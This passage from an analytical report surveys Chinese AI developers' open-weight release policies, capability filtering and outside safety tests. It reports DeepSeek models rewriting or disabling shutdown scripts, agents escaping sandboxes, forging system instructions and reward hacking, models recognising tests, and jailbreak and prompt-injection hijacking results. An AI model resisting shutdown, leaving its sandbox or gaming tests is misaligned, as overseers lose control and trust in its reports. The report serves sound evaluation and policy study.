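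The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves whenever a company releases a stronger closed model. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A DeepSeek model with GLM-5.3's result would be at the very edge of L3 if Mythos Preview were the frontier reference, but well inside L2 if the reference were a much stronger closed model.

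The tiers also rely on open models trailing closed ones. If an open model overtook the frontier reference set in some area, a new model could qualify as both L1, because it is below the best open-weight model, and L3, because it is at the frontier. The cautious choice would be to apply the L3 rule.

### What DeepSeek decides for itself

According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. This is understandable, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how much help from a model would make a biological attack likely. But it also means two careful companies could draw their red lines in different places, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether DeepSeek had moved its own.

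Setting the size of the safety margin takes even more judgement. To calculate a margin, DeepSeek would have to express the remaining risk and the red line in the same units. But a test might show that a model answers 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, while the red line might be that the model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. No accepted formula converts one into the other. 程 lists measuring the margin among the policy's unsolved problems, and in practice the margin may be a written argument rather than a number.

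DeepSeek also has to choose which models belong in each reference set, which tests to compare them on, and how close a result must be to count as "at" the same level. On ExploitBench, the difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance, but it could determine whether DeepSeek treats a model as L2 or L3.

The main internal check is the new AI Technology Ethics Committee. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global reports that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but it is not required to include them. The same committee implements the policy and judges whether it has been implemented properly. Liu doubts that companies will reliably keep commitments of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial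 interests.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this. DeepSeek has promised model cards that confirm it has assessed each model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, and include the results of external evaluations. Once the weights are public, researchers can compare these claims with their own test results.

Outsiders will have much less evidence of DeepSeek's motives when it withholds weights. A model available only through the API looks the same whether the company is worried about misuse or wants to stop competitors from hosting it.

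Independent reviews would help with both problems. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted its tests of V4 Pro 0813. The two companies agreed on payment in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. However, the reported conditions for L2 and L3 do not include such a review.

Employees could in principle raise the alarm if the committee approved a dangerous release. But Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policies and withhold details of their internal safety tests. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

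### Earlier pledges

The idea of setting red lines in advance goes back at least to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments encouraged companies to identify dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model reached them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Zhipu, now Z.ai, was an original signatory. DeepSeek joined similar Chinese commitments that December, but these did not specify when a company should withhold weights.

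DeepSeek published little about its safety testing in the following year. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources as saying that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without releasing the results, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says that the company may have run tests and kept them private, and that V3.2 was probably not dangerous. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would have to publish a summary of its safety test results when it released a model like V3.2.

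### Other Chinese frameworks

Z.ai acted before DeepSeek, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 and publicly citing safety. A Concordia AI researcher said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay that way before. In September, Z.ai and Concordia AI followed with a risk framework specifically for open weights. By 1 October GLM-5.3's weights were public, and Anthropic reported that relatively simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards. A delay gives a developer time to improve a model before release, but it doesn't give the developer any more control over the model afterwards.

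Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, takes a different approach in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones:

- Green: developers can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the model has crossed an early-warning line, and developers should strengthen mitigations and control its deployment.
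- Red: the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as intolerable, and developers should suspend deployment, development or both.

These lines depend on what a model could do, who might misuse it and where it would operate, not on what competitors have released, so the hypothetical DeepSeek model that dropped from L2 to L1 when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 would stay in the same zone. The red zone goes further than DeepSeek's L3 rule, because it can stop development as well as publication.

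Fixed lines are also difficult to use, because someone has to know where to draw them. DeepSeek partly avoids this problem by using comparisons to decide how closely to examine a model and applying red lines only to the models that appear most dangerous.

The yellow zone is also hard to apply to open weights, since nobody can control how a model is deployed once anyone can download it. In tests published with the framework in July 2025, the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Read strictly, the framework would have been a reason not to publish the weights of many models that were already public.

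Concordia AI has helped write Z.ai's and the laboratory's frameworks, and DeepSeek has paid it to test a model. This should make the three approaches easier to compare, but Concordia, China's best-known independent evaluator, would sometimes be judging models against rules it had helped write.

Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax are not known to have published comparable conditions by early December 2026, so outsiders have to infer their limits from their releases. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, and MiniMax is holding M4's weights until it completes its safety reviews. These decisions suggest that the three companies consider some risks serious enough to change or delay a release, but they don't show how dangerous a model would have to be before the companies kept its weights private permanently.

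## What have the developers done in practice?

From August to November 2026, four Chinese companies each took unusual precautions with a flagship model. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Moonshot excluded material on hacking from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as did Tencent for Hy4 and Alibaba for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba also has not published Qwen4-Max's weights. All four companies cited safety, but they also had revenue to consider, and in October the Ministry of Commerce proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools. The order of events helps show which reason mattered most in each case.

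### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to paying users but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws and said it needed time to test and strengthen the controls. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a base model already trained on a large body of text. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training.

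Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights at the end of August.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, so people who downloaded the weights presumably received only the trained refusals. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. However, they work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

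Safety is still the best explanation for the delay. The draft export rules came two months later, and two extra weeks of exclusive sales cannot have earned Z.ai very much. But a delay that short also cost the company little, so it is weak evidence of how much business Z.ai would give up for safety.

Revenue may explain more of what happened with GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched on 23 November without giving a release date for the weights. Xataka argues that the GLM models are now well known enough for Z.ai to charge for access, with safety as the official reason. But Z.ai also kept GLM-5.4 off its regular API until it had finished a safety evaluation, which presumably cost it some sales. The restriction was fairly loose, since Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, was able to reach GLM-5.4 at the same API address with a key from a coding subscription. The longer Z.ai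 keeps the weights private while selling subscriptions, the more likely it is that revenue is the main reason.

### Moonshot and Tencent remove hacking material

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company found hacking-related material in two stages of the model's training and removed it, but kept the general programming content, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The two stages were mid-training, which continues a model's general training on selected texts, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

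Moonshot also published a measure of the precautions' effect. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. If the score counts completed tasks, K3.1 Pro failed twice as often. The Indian Express notes that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, and that no outsider has verified the results.

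Moonshot's phrase "absolute frontier" still allows it to release models with strong hacking abilities. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, far below GPT-6 Astra but far above the 54.4 that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The companies may have run the test differently. If the scores are roughly comparable, Moonshot stayed behind the best closed model but released a model that was better at hacking than the one Z.ai had delayed.

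Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and helping to fix flaws. Tencent left out material on writing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The company also said the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

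Tencent then published the weights on 20 November, but it had already published those of a preview version in late August, as Willison recorded at the time. Anyone can still use the preview, which may have been trained on more offensive material than the final model.

The government's export proposal probably did not cause the filtering, although Ding and Anderson present these changes as following it. The ministry published its draft only about a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and about three weeks before Tencent launched Hy4, and a developer has to choose its training data before it trains the model. Officials may have hinted at the proposal earlier. Revenue does not explain the filtering well either, because a model with weaker security skills is less useful to some customers. Concern about misuse, and about damage to the company's reputation if hackers used its model, fits the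 evidence best.

### Alibaba closes its flagship again

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights and promised smaller open versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Like Tencent, it kept defensive security material in the training data and removed offensive material. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

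Alibaba's internal experts concluded that Qwen4-Max had become substantially better at cyber-defence and considerably safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that the company also said its evaluations had found no evidence that the model would significantly help users carry out dangerous tasks. If these findings are accurate, it is harder to argue that Alibaba kept the weights private for safety.

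Revenue explains Alibaba's decision to close its best models better than this autumn's worries about hacking, because the company began closing them long before those worries arose. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became Alibaba's first major model without open weights. The company aims for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and it earns more cloud revenue if customers can use its best model only through its cloud.

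Alibaba reversed course once, when it decided in July 2026 to open Qwen3.8-Max after keeping Qwen3.7-Max closed in May. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen4-Max. Willison relays the analyst Ben Thompson's theory that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of openness may have influenced the July decision. The draft export rules, which might restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models, could have pushed Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed in November. But Alibaba usually sells its best model and gives away smaller ones, so it would probably have kept Qwen4-Max closed anyway.

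The filtering is harder to explain by revenue, because Alibaba can instead block hacking requests on its own servers. One possible explanation is that the smaller Qwen4 models, which people can download, share some of the same training data.

### What removing a capability can achieve

Teaching a model what it never learned takes more work than removing its refusals. The user needs good examples of attacks, simulated systems for the model to practise on, and enough hardware to train it. Most criminals could not do this with a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

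A well-funded intelligence agency could probably do this. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai changed only the post-training of GLM-5.2 to produce GLM-5.3, yet the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. A group with similar skills and computing power could try the same with Hy4 or K3.1 Pro. It would have to start from a model with less knowledge of attacks, but neither Tencent nor Moonshot could stop it.

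Some hacking ability also remains without any retraining. Tencent and Alibaba deliberately kept the defensive material, and finding a flaw to fix it is much the same work as finding one to exploit it. General programming skill also carries over, which is most likely why K3.1 Pro still scores 81.0% on Moonshot's test. An attacker can also supply missing knowledge by pasting instructions into the prompt or by connecting the model to a search engine and hacking tools.

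A model trained on little offensive material may well be less useful to defenders too. Security teams do penetration testing and reverse engineering every day, and when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff needed a model that could interpret real attack commands.

### How much the developers publish

The widest survey of safety disclosure, by SemiAnalysis, found published safety test results for 31 of 857 model releases, or 3.6%. It covers releases by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Only nine releases had results available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

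SemiAnalysis counted a release only if it could find a specific result for that model, for example on harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count a general statement that the company had tested the model, or a result for a larger model in the same family, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The total includes 116 research models and 741 meant for products. SemiAnalysis cautions against using the percentages to rank the companies, because they name and number their versions differently. It also does not treat a missing result as proof that nobody ran a test.

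The count also gives no figure for American developers, so it doesn't show how they would score by the same rules. The leading American companies publish safety reports for some of their major models, but they too release smaller versions and updates. A more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. These tests matter most for a decision about open weights, and a long list of minor versions does not explain their absence.

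DeepSeek's record over the past year or so is mixed. By September 2025, it had reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks but had not published it. That month, Nature published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, with a safety section in the supplementary material. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, similar to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that a "risk control system" made it safer.

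Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek's technical papers also report a jailbreaking rate for its model up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model no longer refuses it. DeepSeek was candid in publishing this, but its risk control system runs on its own servers and doesn't protect downloaded copies.

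In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek and Z.ai have each since published one. More information also became public about DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 after its release in August 2026. At release, Willison could not find an announcement page and got the benchmark results from copies of a post in the company's WeChat group. By late November, Concordia AI's assessment of the model's cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks was public.

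The charge of opacity is therefore fair for most of the period that SemiAnalysis surveyed, and somewhat less fair since October. Moonshot voluntarily published its unfiltered model's 90.5% score, which shows that the filtering had only a modest effect. Tencent has published a system card. But much of what developers now disclose consists of conclusions that outsiders have to take on trust, such as Alibaba's report that its own experts were satisfied. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists results on sixteen capability benchmarks, including three for cyber skills, but no safety-test results.

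### What the technical papers admit

The developers have been more forthcoming about agents that misbehave during training. Most of these cases involve reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in an unintended way, without doing the task properly. OpenAI said reward hacking was a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal.

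Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, went through the technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026:

- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".
- Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used the network access in their sandboxes (closed test environments) to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-sharing site GitHub.
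- DeepSeek gave the most detail. Its model found other routes to GitHub after the company had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.
- MiniMax has been frank about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots, but has not said whether its agents tried to leave their sandboxes.

Alibaba researchers also compared several companies' models in a paper in late September. They found that GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers, and that Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. They did not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

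According to the notes to its benchmark scores for GLM-5.3, Z.ai removed the code's version history from one cyber test and allowed the agent to reach only a few approved websites, "to prevent the agent from cheating". In another test, Z.ai used a second model to monitor for malicious behaviour. The company probably took these precautions because it did not trust the agent to follow the rules.

None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident in someone else's systems. This is mildly reassuring, but companies choose what to put in their technical papers, and they would most want to leave out an incident that embarrassed them or harmed an outsider. Moonshot's paper does not mention agents leaving the sandbox to find answers, but when the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August, in a sandbox that accidentally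 allowed access to some websites, the model went straight to GitHub.

### Z.ai's vulnerability ledger

Z.ai's experiment with publishing software flaws shows how the authorities can limit disclosure even when a company favours it. Before launching GLM-5.3, Z.ai worked with Chinese security teams to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. After experts checked the findings and removed duplicates, the company counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. It set up a public Security Disclosure Ledger to track them. At launch, 53 of the findings were public, and Z.ai kept the rest under embargo while it notified the projects.

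An embargo gives a program's maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. Security researchers often allow about 90 days. The warnings gave maintainers a head start, but Z.ai published the weights after two weeks, when most of the remaining 2,383 vulnerabilities were probably still unfixed. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could then use it to search the same programs for the same flaws.

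Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website, where it now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. According to Colville, Z.ai had said the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public, so secrecy alone does not explain the removal. Chinese rules govern how researchers and companies may disclose vulnerabilities, and Colville sees the case as a sign that labs can disclose only as much as the government allows. The order of events supports this reading but does not prove that an official told Z.ai to remove the page.

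Maintainers may still receive every warning through the state databases, but outsiders have lost a convenient way to check how many of the 2,436 vulnerabilities Z.ai has reported and how many the projects have fixed.

### Duties to disclose

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Chinese companies for China's binding incident-reporting rules, which the reviewers thought gave those companies stronger baseline accountability on some points than Western companies have. A regulator who learns of an incident can order the company to fix the cause. But the company does not have to tell the public, so foreign users who have downloaded the model may never hear about the incident.

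In the United States, no comprehensive federal law guarantees public disclosure either. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that a federal bill called the Frontier Act would require transparency and incident reports from all covered developers. Larger ones would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent annual audit. SemiAnalysis reads China's binding rules as mainly governing AI applications and their effects on users, without requiring developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

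Much of what the public knows about American incidents has come from victims and voluntary reports. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI published its own account. Colville thinks both routes are less reliable in China, because the victim of a serious incident also has to report it to the authorities but has no duty to tell the public.

In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said that its Hunyuan models were not involved, that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it would strengthen controls on agents' internet access. Unintended browsing is much less serious than a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, so this disclosure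 is weak evidence that a Chinese company would be equally open about a break-in.

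## What have outside tests of Chinese models found?

Because the developers publish few safety results, much of the evidence about their models comes from outside tests. In 2026, two Beijing safety organisations, Concordia AI and Fangcun AI, each tested a DeepSeek model and found that it sometimes disabled the mechanism meant to shut it down. The American and British governments tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that year. They found that the Chinese models trailed the best American ones in dangerous skills and had large gaps in their safeguards.

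### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

DeepSeek commissioned this assessment for a fee agreed in advance and had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model as a "black box", sending requests through an API and studying the responses without examining the weights. It ran the tests with and without additional guardrails. It compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the April version of V4 Pro.

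| Risk area | Main findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, which lowers the skill they need, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make certain laboratory work, with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to understand |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest of the tested models in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
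| Harmful manipulation | Is worse at covert manipulation than the April version; avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more than that version did, but clearly less than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, but sometimes rewrites shutdown scripts |

The cyber finding does not rule out a good deal of harm, because an attacker does not need a model that can do everything alone. The Vapor Panda hackers, for example, had a human operator directing their agents.

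In the shutdown tests, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the script that would have switched it off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) led with this result, which came a few weeks after Beijing warned that advanced models showed signs of escaping human control. The 12% rate is the better guide for someone using a well-guarded service, while someone who downloads the weights and adds no protection would get a rate closer to 40%.

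Concordia AI also tried to get around the model's safeguards with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes approach based on the model's responses. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised robustness against these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

An earlier test by the American research group FAR.AI reached a similar conclusion. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. DeepSeek still made real progress between April and August. In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro 0813 with guardrails on was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

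### Why a less capable model can be riskier

V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight model in all five areas, but Concordia AI warns that releasing the model could still create risks. The amount of harm depends on what a model can do, how often it complies with harmful requests, and what barriers remain when it complies.

Suppose Model A could complete 60 of 100 harmful tasks, but its refusals and its developer's filters stopped 95% of attempts, so about 3 would succeed. Model B could complete only 30, but its safeguards stopped just half the attempts, so about 15 would succeed. An attacker would complete five times as many tasks with Model B, even though it is half as capable. If Model B's weights are public and the attacker removes its refusals, all 30 would succeed. Model A's total would stay at about 3 as long as its developer keeps it on a guarded server.

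These figures are invented, and real tasks also differ in how much damage they do. A model that can complete one very destructive attack may be more dangerous than one that helps with a hundred petty frauds.

This is why it matters whether DeepSeek's release tiers rank models by risk or only by capability.

### Fangcun AI's shutdown tests

Fangcun tested a newer and smaller model, V4.1 Flash-1017, in 34 evaluations of how it behaves as an agent. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no funding, free computing or special access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October. DeepSeek released this version on 17 October, so runs before that date presumably used an earlier version.

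The evaluations tested whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

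The size of this drop is evidence against the model having a settled aim of staying switched on. A model with that aim would probably resist in many more than 2% of cases, whatever its instructions. A simpler explanation is that the model was trying to finish its task, which shutdown would have prevented. In the first condition, it had no instructions about whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown mattered more. Fangcun's researchers interpret the result similarly, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

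If this explanation is right, operators can prevent most of the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions. But an operator could easily forget the sentence, and someone running a private copy could leave it out on purpose. Even a 2% failure rate would mean about 20 failures in 1,000 shutdowns under the same conditions.

In another of Fangcun's tests, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory during a long task, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere with that program. A single incident is little evidence of how often such things happen, but it suggests that a clear instruction may not be enough when following it would hold up the work.

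Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that reinforcement learning can lead models to strategies their developers did not expect. People usually count such a strategy as an improvement when it stays within the rules of a test, but in real work it may cross a boundary that people have set. Dong therefore argues that developers can't rely on training alone and that agents also need outside monitoring while they run. Shutdown controls are probably safest on a system that the agent cannot change.

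Fangcun's 39% and Concordia AI's 40% aren't directly comparable, because the two groups tested different models in different scenarios. Fangcun's figure also includes the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's public API, whereas Concordia AI's comes from tests without guardrails. In both studies, DeepSeek's models sometimes interfered with shutdown, but the similar figures don't show that the rate has stayed the same from one model to the next.

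### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tested the capabilities and cost of the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not its safeguards. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some non-public ones, which developers can't train for, so its estimate is probably better.

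In July, CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and looked at safeguards as well. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results describe what a user gets without Z.ai's filters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a mixed picture:

- **Hacking requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits, where the instructions did not state a harmful purpose.
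- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.
- **Hijacking.** In these tests, an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an agent reads. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

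In the hacking tests, whether a model helped depended heavily on how the request was worded. A model is likely to refuse someone who says they want to break into a company's network, but it may help someone who presents the same work as a technical exercise.

CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, as the public receives them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any service-level filters. This is a fair comparison of what people can use, but it doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

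Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. For this comparison, the institutes switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to measure ability rather than willingness.

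| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model achieved the most severe outcome | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two strongest American models. The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to establish the true success rate, and in a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

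The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm, and was designed with a route to the end. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

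These results are already a poor guide to Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reports an ExploitBench score of 74.7 for it, while the governments measured 32% for K3. Moonshot may have set up the test differently, but the gap is so large that the newer model is probably much better at building exploits.

### Tencent's outside review of Hy4

In early November, Tencent had two outside firms assess the risks of Hy4 before it released the weights. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* names them as Fangcun and Alice, a start-up with Israeli and American roots. Neither Báo Mới nor Stan gives the firms' findings, and the safety claims reported by Sunil and Baptista came from Tencent's internal specialists. At launch, Tencent promised to publish a safety testing report with the weights.

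Tencent could still have fixed a serious problem at that point, whereas Concordia AI's results for DeepSeek came out about three months after the date in the model's version number. But Tencent had already published the weights of a Hy4 preview in August, so the review could protect people only from any new risks in the final version.

### Models that recognise a test

Many of these results depend on the model behaving as it would in normal use. Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash-1017 often appeared to recognise it was being evaluated. Concordia AI checked its logs for this problem, called evaluation awareness, and found it was common on two benchmarks, one of which measures resistance to shutdown. The shutdown rates are therefore among the less certain findings in both studies.

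According to Hoje Macau, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in late November that several leading models could recognise safety tests, including models from both DeepSeek and the American company Meta.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests will make it look safer than it is. *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of models both in conversation and when they control robots, provides some evidence for this. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning could be read, signs of suspicion appeared in 19% of cases where the model responded only once, and in 6% of those where it acted repeatedly and saw the results. Most of these cases involved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

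This does not prove that suspicion makes the model safer, since an obviously dangerous task might make it more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. Suspicion can also lead the model to comply. In one case, it reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then guessed that the testers wanted it to complete the task, and went ahead. Overall, *SayDo* finds that suspicion has no systematic influence on outcomes.

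The same uncertainty applies to Fangcun's drop from 39% to 2%. An instruction to allow shutdown shows what the operator wants, but it may also reveal what the testers are checking, so part of the drop could come from the model giving the expected answer. Fangcun could learn more by hiding the same choice inside ordinary work, where a model would be less likely to recognize a test.

The DeepSeek model's high share of suspicious cases also partly reflects how much of its reasoning researchers can see. *SayDo* had only summaries of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's models rarely returned any. A closed model could suspect a test just as often without leaving evidence outsiders can read.

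### Scripted scenarios and unmodified copies

In a shutdown test, the designers write a scenario in which a model has a task, learns that someone is about to switch it off, and has enough access to prevent this. Many real agents will never be in that position, so a 40% resistance rate in the test doesn't mean that 40% of real shutdowns would fail. The rate applies only to that situation, and nobody has good figures for how often it occurs.

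Scripts can also miss dangers their writers did not foresee. Concordia AI saw some tendency in V4 Pro 0813 to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though it found few exact shortcuts. In Frontier Security's test in August, Kimi K3 escaped an environment the UK institute had developed and reached information beyond it, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. Such behaviour can make a model look better at a task than it is, while revealing a risk the test was not meant to measure.

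For open weights, the biggest gap in these tests is that they left the models' trained refusals in place. CAISI says its results on GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it measured only what they could achieve through prompts. Concordia AI's jailbreak tests also give a lower bound, since a user who removes the refusals from downloaded weights does not need a jailbreak.

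### Who pays the testers

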